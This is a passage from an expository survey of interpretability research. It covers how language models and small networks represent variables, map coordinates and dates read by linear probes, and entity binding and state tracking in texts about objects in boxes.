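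This code is nonlinear in a stronger sense than a circle is, but it is still a sum, and adding the right vector changes a token. In the example, subtracting 1 from $h$ switches the second token from $+1$ to $-1$, whatever the first one is. Csordás and colleagues edited the real networks similarly, by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the chosen position.

They compared these edits with edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence:

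| Width of the GRU | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Width clearly affects the format, since linear subspaces appear only in the wider networks. But limited width alone doesn't prevent them. Csordás and colleagues also trained control networks with at most 64 units that didn't receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, and found linear subspaces in these. How a network has to use the stored tokens therefore matters too. The magnitude edits also worked in wide networks, so the linear and magnitude-based descriptions can both apply to the same network.

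There is little sign of this code in transformers. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists many linear, circular and spiral examples from transformers, but lists this code only for a GRU. One likely reason is that a GRU has to fit the whole sequence into one vector, whereas a transformer can use attention to access earlier tokens. GRUs also have gates that control how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, these gates closed gradually, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Vector length can also carry information in transformers. In the weekday experiments, vectors were shorter when a sentence was less definite about the day, but this is different from storing several tokens in layers along the same directions.

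### The search for belief simplices in Gemma

Small transformers encode the probabilities for a process with three hidden states as points in a triangle, the simplest *simplex* beyond a line segment. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and any other point is a mixture of the corners. If a language model tracked which of three kinds of text it was reading, its activations might form a triangle too.

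In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplices in layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Levinson took the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder, grouped those that lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a simplex to each group's activations. Thirteen groups looked promising, eleven with three corners and two with four. As a control, Levinson put the directions into random groups of the same sizes and kept the three groups that passed the same geometric screening.

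Several features that respond to different kinds of text may together produce a triangular cloud of activations without representing probabilities. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Three of the 13 groups passed this test for points near the corners and four for points in the interior. Two passed both, so five passed at least once. According to the text and the individual results, none of the three controls passed either version, although a table caption lists one as passing.

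This test rules out that a single feature accounts for all the predictive power. It is fairly lenient, though, because a position in a triangle contains two independent numbers and a single feature contains only one. A stricter test would compare the position with all the group's features together. Levinson acknowledges that the 26 features in the group with the strongest predictive result may combine several distinctions rather than form one mixture.

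Levinson also tried to steer the model from one corner to another, and had a second language model judge whether the continuation matched the target corner's description. Only eight of the 13 groups had corners clear enough for this test. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, while the random controls scored between 0.150 and 0.358. One control scored higher than seven of the eight real groups.

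The remaining group had the highest score, 0.419, and was the only one to both pass the predictive test and qualify for steering with a positive score. Its corners seemed to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. But the second-person corner was unreliable even without steering, since the judge recognised its text only 7% of the time. Most of the steering effect came from moving between third and first person. The group also failed the predictive test in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. The evidence therefore supports an axis between third and first person better than a full triangle. Levinson excluded two-cornered simplices from the search because they are no different from linear features.

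Levinson describes the results as preliminary and does not claim to show that Gemma tracks probabilities. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so we can't compare the triangles with them. Even in a toy transformer with five known processes, the method recovered the hidden probabilities with an average $R^2$ of only 0.61. The search also covered only one layer of one model.

The weekday study offers a little evidence against a simplex-shaped code for weekdays. If a model represented uncertainty between two days as a mixture, "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" should produce a point between them. Instead, most activations stayed close to one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. However, such sentences describe how often something happens on each day rather than uncertainty about which day it is.

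### What carried over

Circles are the clearest example of a format found in both small and large models. Small transformers used them for modular arithmetic, and interventions show that language models use them for addition and questions about dates. The evidence for belief simplices in large models is weak at best, and the magnitude code has so far been found in GRUs but not in transformers.

A variable's structure only partly predicted its format. Weekdays and months form circles, but in GPT-2 the years of the twentieth century also lie on a circle, even though 1999 isn't next to 1900. Character counts don't repeat either, yet their code is curved. A curved code is therefore poor evidence that a variable is cyclic. The periods in the codes for numbers reflect decimal notation more than the numbers themselves.

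A variable's structure thus predicts which values will lie close together better than it predicts the exact shape of the code, which also depends on what the model has to compute. Adding numbers favours representing them as angles, and recognising one particular line length favours a curve from which a weighted sum can pick out that length. Most of these codes can still be read linearly once the probe has enough dimensions, so a search for single directions could miss much of the format for facts with many possible values.

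## Places and dates in web-trained language models, and the effect of scale

Language models learn small sets of common words, such as weekdays and months, but also where tens of thousands of places are and when many events happened. Several studies have tried to read these facts from activations as coordinates and dates. The first large test was Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023).

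### Reading coordinates and dates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names and headlines with known locations or dates. Three contain places, with about 39,600 around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 19,800 in New York City. The others contain 37,500 historical figures with their years of death, 31,300 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,400 New York Times headlines with their publication dates. For the world dataset, they dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model might not know them.

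They ran each name through a model, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W\ \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name, and the same row of $Y$ holds its coordinates or date. They scored the probes on other names using $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The table shows the results for three sizes of Llama-2, about 60% of the way through the layers, with the linear probe first and a nonlinear probe second:

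| Parameters | World | United States | New York City | Year of death | Release date | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.564 / 0.467 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.645 / 0.656 |
| 70 billion | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 | 0.835 / 0.839 | 0.885 / 0.884 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

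Probe accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location or date before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. The nonlinear probes never beat the linear ones by more than about 0.02 and sometimes did worse, so a weighted sum recovers nearly everything that a small nonlinear network can.

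Other studies found a larger gap between linear and nonlinear probes. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) probed GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, which both have fewer than two billion parameters. Nonlinear probes consistently predicted city locations better than linear ones. The probes used an average over all the tokens of a prompt, and some minimised distance on a sphere instead of errors in degrees, so model size isn't the only difference from the Llama-2 experiments.

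A model can learn a map that linear probes recover poorly. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), models had to learn the positions of places from local descriptions. Linear probes missed the true positions by an average of 4.99 in one test and 18.68 in another, while nonlinear probes missed by 1.18 and 3.01. In the second test, the linear probes explained only about 68% of the variation in the coordinates.

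### Countries and centuries outside the probe's training data

A probe could reach a high score even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model had one direction for each country and no other geographic information. The probe could learn each country's latitude from its training labels, multiply the activation along each country's direction by that latitude, and add up the results. It would place every French town at the centre of France, but its $R^2$ would still be high because most of the variation in latitude is between countries.

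Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by training the probe without a whole country, state or century, then testing it on the names left out. For each name, they measured *proximity error*, the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to that name's true location than its own predicted position is. It is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Dataset | Block left out | 7 billion: block included | 7 billion: block left out | 70 billion: block included | 70 billion: block left out |
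|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | state | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | borough | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Year of death | century | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release date | decade | 0.147 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headline date | year | 0.258 | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The errors for unseen countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes usually put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the models represent geography themselves, because features for larger regions, such as continents, could produce the same result. The probes for dates lost much less accuracy, but an unseen century usually has known centuries on both sides, so the probe can mostly interpolate.

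The researchers also checked whether a model uses separate codes for different kinds of place. They trained probes on every kind of place except one, such as natural landmarks, and then tested them on the kind they had left out. For the largest model, the probes' error on the world dataset rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of the code seems to be shared.

### Better accuracy without a clear change of format

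Larger Llama-2 models gave more accurate readouts on every dataset, with the biggest gains where the smallest model did worst. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, $R^2$ rose by 0.03 for world places, 0.14 for New York City and 0.18 for headlines.

These gains don't seem to come from a more linear format. If the small model had stored the same locations less linearly, the advantage of nonlinear probes should have shrunk as the models grew, but on the world dataset it was 0.016, 0.020 and 0.015 for the three models. Size also made little difference to the error on unseen countries, which was 0.170, 0.156 and 0.164, though it did help with unseen years and decades. The larger models therefore seem to store more locations and dates, but the results don't show that they arrange countries in a flatter or more regular map.

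The amount of training data probably matters as well as model size. The Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on two trillion. The largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, is nearly the same size as the smallest Llama-2, so the number of parameters can't explain the gap between those two, although the families also differ in other ways. Comparing checkpoints of a single model would isolate the effect of longer training, but Gurnee and Tegmark left that to future work.

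Probes recover the locations of obscure places less accurately. Scores were lowest for the New York City dataset, which includes many little-known schools, churches and housing projects. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) split the world dataset by whether each place appears in a published collection of vectors for Wikipedia articles. Probes on Llama-2-7B explained about 90% of the variation in location for places in the collection and 70% for the rest. If the missing places are also less documented, the drop is consistent with an effect of how often a place appears in the training data. Merullo and colleagues found that frequency also predicts which factual relations are linear. Their finding concerns the map from a subject to an object, whereas here frequency may affect only how accurately the model has learned each location.

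Models trained on both images and text show a similar trend with size. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the $R^2$ for landmark coordinates rose from 0.53 to 0.70 and then 0.73 as MetaCLIP models grew from 87 to 300 and 600 million parameters. An image-only model with a billion parameters scored 0.39, though it also had less training. Nonlinear probes did not do significantly better for any model, so here too the models differed much more in accuracy than in how linear their representations were.

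Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on the reverse task, describing a place from its coordinates. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, they gave Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked what was there. Without further training, Qwen and gpt-oss scored below a baseline that picked a random description from the training set, and Gemma scored only slightly above it. The reference descriptions came from Airbnb listings and the scores rewarded similar wording, so a random listing had an advantage in style. Even so, a model that can link a place name to a position evidently can't always recall the place from its numerical coordinates.

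After further training on these cities, the models recalled descriptions of familiar locations best when the coordinates were written as text. A continuous encoding worked better in regions missing from the training data. This may be because text coordinates identify each training location exactly, but nearby locations don't necessarily have similar tokens.

### How word co-occurrence can produce a map

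Text contains geographic information even when it doesn't mention coordinates, because writers tend to mention nearby places together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this can lead to a linear readout. They assume that how often two place names appear together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

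$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that names $i$ and $j$ occur near each other in text, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the places. Their proofs concern *static word embeddings*, which give each word a single vector whatever the context. Training gives these vectors dot products of roughly

$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} = \log C(d_{ij})$$

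The separate frequencies cancel, so the dot products depend only on distance. For evenly spaced places, the principal components of such vectors are waves across the map, and the largest components have the longest wavelengths.

Places along a single line show why a linear probe works on these waves. If the positions run from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ and co-occurrence falls off slowly with distance, the largest component is close to $\sin(\pi x/2)$, which rises steadily from one end to the other. The best straight-line fit from this component to $x$ has an $R^2$ of 0.986. The other components are shorter waves, which make the vectors follow a curve through several dimensions. A linear probe can thus read position almost perfectly from vectors that lie on a curve, as it did for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

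Real places aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the predicted components numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. The resulting patterns agreed well with word embeddings and with a language model's activations, with the largest components varying slowly across the country. This comparison is more qualitative than their results for months and years, for which they derived the curve's shape exactly.

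The geometry doesn't depend on a few pairs of names either. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is ambiguous). Many other words carry seasonal information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". They expect the same for geography, where words for a place's climate, language and institutions appear near its name.

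### How much static word vectors recover

Barenholtz measured how well word associations can explain Gurnee and Tegmark's result. He represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" was the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "sea". He then fitted the same kind of linear probe, with the same division of names into training and test sets. Three sets of published word vectors gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. In most cases, this was more than half of Llama-2's score.

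The words most associated with eastern or western places suggest what the probe relies on. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to American universities and cities. None of these words describes a position, but together they help the probe sort places by region.

Averaged word vectors can't tell apart places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore added a stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Its training uses the words around links to the article and the article's links with others. The table compares the representations on the names for which these vectors exist:

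| Representation | Places: $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: $R^2$ | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
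| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match the $R^2$ of Pythia-2.8B on places and of Llama-2-7B on years of death. They have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already matched to the right place or person, whereas a language model has to work out the referent from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets.

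Pythia and the article vectors have the same $R^2$, but Pythia's median error in kilometres is about half as large. $R^2$ depends on squared errors, which give a lot of weight to a few places predicted to be on the wrong continent, so it can hide a large difference in typical precision. The article vectors still show that fixed associations can produce a score that would otherwise look like good evidence of a map.

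### What a language model has to add

Most of the variation in both datasets lies between groups. Barenholtz found that predicting each place's coordinates from the average for its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama-2-7B's predictions are less accurate, and within a country they correlate with the true latitudes at only 0.35 and with the longitudes at 0.23. For GloVe, the correlations are about 0.06 and 0.05. He concludes that the language model's advantage over GloVe is mostly in assigning places to the right country, which richer word associations could also do.

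The low correlations understate what the model encodes within countries. A probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right, so it may miss finer differences. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country membership could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53, and they were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what GloVe vectors could predict. Llama-2 therefore encodes some local geography that GloVe vectors can't linearly predict.

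Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States support the same conclusion, since the $R^2$ still reached 0.80 to 0.86 even though all of the places are in one country. But state membership might explain much of that score, and Barenholtz didn't test static vectors on this dataset.

Comparing people who died in the same century is a harsh test of how a model represents dates. The years of death span nearly 2,800 years, and Llama-2's median error is about a century, so we shouldn't expect it to order these people. It barely does, with a correlation of 0.12, but a model with this result could still have a coarse timeline.

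A better test leaves out long periods. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and predicted the dates in each from the other four. Llama-2 had an $R^2$ of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while every static representation scored below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. The article vectors scored −0.27, although they had matched Llama-2 when the names were divided at random. The language models' activations seem to order periods in a way that generalizes slightly better to unseen ones, but an $R^2$ of 0.19 is weak evidence for a timeline.

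Linear probes could not place a continent left out of their training, whichever representation they used. For Llama-2, $R^2$ was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is evidence against a flat map of the whole world. It is weaker evidence against a curved map like the one Karkada and colleagues describe, because a linear probe trained on one part of a curved surface may point in the wrong direction elsewhere.

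Barenholtz recommends that researchers compare every probe with static vectors for the same items, and report what kind of advantage the probe has as well as its size. Beating that baseline is better evidence of a map when the task is hard to do from associations, such as ordering the towns within a country or locating an unseen region. Another good test is an item whose location conflicts with its usual associations, such as Paris, Texas. The largest language model he used was Llama-2-7B, so larger models may do better on these tests.

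### Whether models use the coordinates

A map learned from word co-occurrence could still help a model predict the next word as well as any other map, because later layers can use whatever the activations contain. Karkada and colleagues argue that language models use this kind of geometry, but their examples are weekday arithmetic, analogies and line breaks. There is less causal evidence that models use it for places and dates.

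Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activation at different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried.

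They also set single neurons to zero and, for each one, looked at the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mainly descriptions of climate. For another, they were about Europe, and in five of them the next word was "Europe" itself. For the two time neurons, many were titles of albums and songs. These neurons clearly affect related text, but these are only the worst cases, and a neuron for "European topics" could produce the same pattern as one for longitude.

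Chen and colleagues edited whole activation vectors in GPT-Neo. They moved the representation of Tokyo until a probe placed it at Buenos Aires, then passed the result to a separate classifier that predicts a city's country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but its predicted country didn't change. Random changes to the activations had no effect on the classifier's overall accuracy.

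Chen and colleagues also tested the model's own predictions, using prompts that end in "is located in the country of". Editing the activations to reduce the probe's error raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Editing them in the opposite direction reduced accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that better coordinates helped so little because the model was already close to its best, but it had been wrong about half the time, which left room for improvement.

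The large drop is hard to interpret because increasing the probe's error over 80 steps can push an activation far outside the range that later layers normally receive, which would damage predictions whether or not those layers use coordinates. Chen and colleagues report no random edit of the same size for this task. The Tokyo experiment is more specific because the scores changed in the expected direction, but the effect was much weaker than in Othello-GPT, where editing one square usually changed the predicted moves correctly.

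Even when a nearly exact map can be decoded from a model, a separate test is needed to show that the model uses it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a transformer's features for Manhattan street intersections predicted both coordinates of unseen intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988. The same readout on a network with random weights scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so about half of that score is available without training. The study doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates, although it reports causal evidence for another kind of spatial information.

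### Objects above, below and behind one another

Experiments with place names test what a model has stored about the real world. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues instead described small invented scenes. They combined 61 household objects with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) to make sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and recorded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

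Tehenan and colleagues found that linear probes identified the relation with 100% accuracy in all three layers tested. But the sentence contains the word "above" or "below", so a probe can succeed by detecting that word. Static vectors for the words in the sentence would also distinguish the relations, and the paper doesn't report a baseline that uses them. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a scene.

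Their evidence for a spatial code comes from comparing the directions for different relations. In a space with three axes, the direction for "above" should be the opposite of the one for "below", and the direction for "above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of those for "above" and "to the right". They compared the average activation for each diagonal relation with the sum of the averages for its two component relations. In layer 24, the average cosine similarity was 0.40 in the full activation space and 0.99 after they projected the vectors onto two principal components.

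The cosine similarity of 0.40 in the full space means that the direction of the sum accounts for only about 16% of the squared length of the diagonal relation's vector. All four diagonals matched closely in the plane, which does show a regular arrangement, but high values are much easier to get there than in the model's 3,072 dimensions. Two random directions in a plane have an average cosine similarity of 0.64, ignoring sign. In the full space, left and right were nearly exact opposites, with a score of 0.96 out of 1, but front and behind scored only 0.11.

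Tehenan and colleagues then added each relation's direction to the activations at the last token and asked the model where the object was. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the intended relation:

| Intended relation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| above | 100% |
| below | 100% |
| left | 100% |
| right | 79% |
| in front | 62% |
| behind | 5% |

The overall rate was 74.3%, so the directions can control the answer. But the answer is the same word that distinguished the sentences. Adding the direction for "above" might move the cup in an internal scene, or it might just make the model more likely to write "above". An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking a question whose answer follows from the edited position without naming it. If the edit puts the cup above the table and the text puts a lamp above the cup, the model should answer that the lamp is above the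 table.

### Comparison with Othello-GPT

The frame of reference for places and dates looks fixed, because one set of probe weights works for all the names, but the particular axes come from the probe's labels. A linear map with a constant term can shift the origin and rotate or stretch the axes, so a model that encoded distances north and east of New York would give the same $R^2$ as one that used latitude and longitude (ignoring the curvature of the Earth). Probes could distinguish between two frames in Othello because the relative labels reverse after every move, but a list of separate place names contains no such reversal.

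The geometry is also linear, in that a weighted sum can recover it, but much less exactly than in Othello-GPT. Linear probes on Othello-GPT reached 99% accuracy, compared with 81% for Garg's baseline, which ignored flips, so the probes removed nearly all of the baseline's errors. The vectors for Wikipedia articles leave 21% of the variation in coordinates unexplained and Llama-2-7B leaves about 10%, so the language model removes only about half of what the vectors leave. Accuracy and unexplained variation are different measures, but word associations clearly explain more of the result for places than simple facts about the moves do for Othello.

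Othello-GPT encodes nearly every square for most of the game, while language models encode the locations of well-known places better than those of obscure ones. The main probes read only the last token of each name, so they don't show whether the location remains available later in a text.

The biggest difference from Othello-GPT is where the facts come from. Othello-GPT has to compute a new board for each game, and the token E3 alone doesn't determine who owns any disc 20 moves later. A language model learns Lima's latitude during training and can retrieve it from the name, which is why fixed vectors can come so close. But a character's location can change during a story, so a model with a perfect map could still lose track of her when she flies from Lima to Oslo.

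## How language models track situations that change within a text

To follow a character from Lima to Oslo, a model has to combine what a text first states with later events that change it. Researchers often study this with objects in boxes, because the true state is easy to work out. Take this text:

*The key is in Box A. The cup is in Box B. The hat is in Box C. Swap the contents of Box A and Box B. Box A contains the*

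| After reading | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the three opening sentences | key | cup | hat |
| the swap | cup | key | hat |

The next word should be "cup", although no sentence puts the cup in Box A. A model that represented boxes the way Othello-GPT represents squares would encode the whole bottom row at every position after the swap. But a model could also keep each fact at the tokens where it first appeared and work out what is in Box A only when it needs this to predict the next word. Its representation at the last token would then contain only part of the world state, even if all its answers were right.

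### Entity states in BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas looked for representations of changing states in BART and T5, two language models pretrained on broad text, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained the models further on two simple domains. In Alchemy, a text lists the coloured liquid in each beaker and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix. In TextWorld, a player moves through a text game, opening doors and picking things up.

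Linear probes then had to recover the final state of each beaker or object. For Alchemy, the probe used only the tokens that describe a beaker's initial contents. In the box example, this would mean taking the activations at "The key is in Box A" and recovering that Box A now contains the cup. The table shows how often the probes got everything right about one entity, and about the whole situation:

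| | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: whole state | TextWorld: one entity | TextWorld: whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 with pretraining and further training | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5 with pretraining only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Best model with further training only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

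Most of the probes' success came from pretraining, so models seem to learn something about changing states from broad text. But the Alchemy result is modest. Ignoring all the instructions would give the correct state for 62.7% of beakers, and the best probe removes only about a third of the remaining errors. In TextWorld, the best probe removes more than four fifths of the errors made by the best simple guess.

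In Alchemy, the models encoded each beaker's state in that beaker's own description. In slides for a talk, Andreas (2021) reported that a probe on just the word for the beaker's colour was right 74.3% of the time for BART, while a probe on the next beaker's colour was right 34.5% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. In TextWorld, the information was more spread out. Reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered accuracy for T5 only from 94.6% to 93.2%.

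Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use these states. They took two texts about the same beakers. In one text the first beaker is emptied, and in the other the second is. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the run where it is emptied into the run where the first beaker is emptied, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. After this edit, 75.4% of T5's next instructions made sense with both beakers empty, up from 37.9%. For BART, the share rose from 20.4% to 57.7%.

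The models still made limited use of the state. The 2022 thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* added descriptions of the true state to the training data for Alchemy. This significantly improved predictions of both states and text, so ordinary training had left some useful information about the beakers unlearned or unused.

The Alchemy probes depend on the encoders of BART and T5, which let every token attend to later tokens, so the activations at a beaker's description can reflect an instruction that comes after it. Most current language models process text from left to right. They compute their activations at "The key is in Box A" before they reach the swap, and can't revise them afterwards. They have to record the change at later tokens or work it out when they reach the question.

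### Tags that link an object to its box

Before it can track changes, a model has to encode which object belongs to which box, a problem called *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it in short texts, such as one that puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA-30B gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, which they call a *binding ID*. The model appears to add the tag to the activations as a vector:

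$$Z_{\text{entity}} = f_E(e_k) + b_E(k) \qquad Z_{\text{attribute}} = f_A(a_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e_k$ and $a_k$ are the entity and attribute of pair $k$, counting from 0. The $f$ vectors encode their identities, and the $b$ vectors encode the tag. In the box example, "Box A" and "key" would carry tag 0, and "Box B" and "cup" tag 1. To identify what Box A contained before the swap, the model retrieves the object with tag 0.

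Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by averaging activations over many texts, then used it to swap the tags of the two countries. The model had placed Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, but after the swap it placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags of the two people had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, with at least 97% accuracy, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Shifting the words' position encodings hardly affected the answers, so the tags don't simply record where a word appears in the text.

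Tags also carried over between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, the model was 88% accurate with tags estimated from the same task, and between 71% and 87% accurate with tags from three other short tasks, such as one about coloured shapes. With tags from longer biographies, accuracy was only 47%, where chance is 33%. The interventions worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which a model bound its facts in another way, so these tags are common but not universal.

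Tags that combine by addition only work while the objects stay at separate tokens. Suppose attention copied the key and the cup, with their tags, into a single vector. The result would be the same whichever object had which tag:

$$f_A(\text{key}) + b_A(0) + f_A(\text{cup}) + b_A(1) = f_A(\text{cup}) + b_A(0) + f_A(\text{key}) + b_A(1)$$

If a language model added the tags for all its facts into one vector, that vector would show that the text mentions a key and a cup, but not which box holds which. Othello-GPT can fit its whole board into one vector because each combination of a square and a label has its own direction. In the tensor product account, that direction comes from multiplying the representations of the square and the label. A language model that relied only on additive tags would have to keep its facts at separate positions in the text.

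### Reading out a set of propositions

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) used binding to read a description of the world from a model's activations. Ordinary probes first identify the names and properties at each token. The method then compares tokens within a *binding subspace*, a set of directions in which tokens that belong together are similar. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." it should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist), because "Greg" matches "nurse" more closely than it matches "physicist".

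Feng and colleagues tested the probes in a closed world with a fixed list of predicates and properties. They trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. They also found that a model can encode the right facts and still give a wrong answer. In three settings where models gave answers that conflicted with the text, including prompt injection (where someone plants instructions in the model's input), the recovered propositions still matched the text.

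This method gathers its propositions from many tokens, unlike a probe for Othello-GPT's board. It would also need an extra step for situations that change. In a left-to-right model, "Box A" and "key" in the opening sentence still carry the same tag after the swap, so a probe on those tokens would output that Box A contains the key.

### Looking back for the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can use such tags to fetch a fact. The mechanism is called a *lookback*. Oh and Demberg (2026) summarise it in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*: a pointer at a later token matches an address at an earlier one. The model then attends to the earlier token and copies its content, the payload. Without the swap, the last token of the box text would hold tag 0 as its pointer, and the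 model would match it to tag 0 at "key" and copy "key".

Attention suits this kind of search because a head compares a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector from an earlier token (the key). The query can hold the pointer, and the key can hold the address.

A blog post by jackransome, *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, describes one experiment on lookbacks. It uses two stories that differ only in the order in which they introduce two people, each with a drink. Copying the last token's activations from one story into the other, at certain layers, makes the model name the other person's drink. Those activations must have contained something like "the person introduced second", because the answer would have stayed the same if they had contained the person's name or the drink itself.

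Order alone is an unreliable guide in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Pointers based on order worked well for entities near the beginning or end of a text, but those for entities in the middle also pointed to neighbouring entities. The models supplemented them with two other mechanisms. A *lexical* one finds the object through the name it belongs to, such as "Box D", and a *reflexive* one points directly to the object. A probe for order-based pointers alone would therefore miss part of how a model binds facts.

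### A swap that takes effect at the question

Lookbacks explain how a model retrieves a fact that hasn't changed. Oh and Demberg studied what happens after a swap like the one in the box text, using two Gemma models and two Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The model could rewrite the contents of both boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original tags and redirect the pointer when the question comes. In the second case, the pointer for each swapped box would take the other box's tag, and the pointers for all other boxes would stay the same. Box A's pointer would change from tag 0 to tag 1, so the model would fetch the cup, which received tag 1 in the opening sentences.

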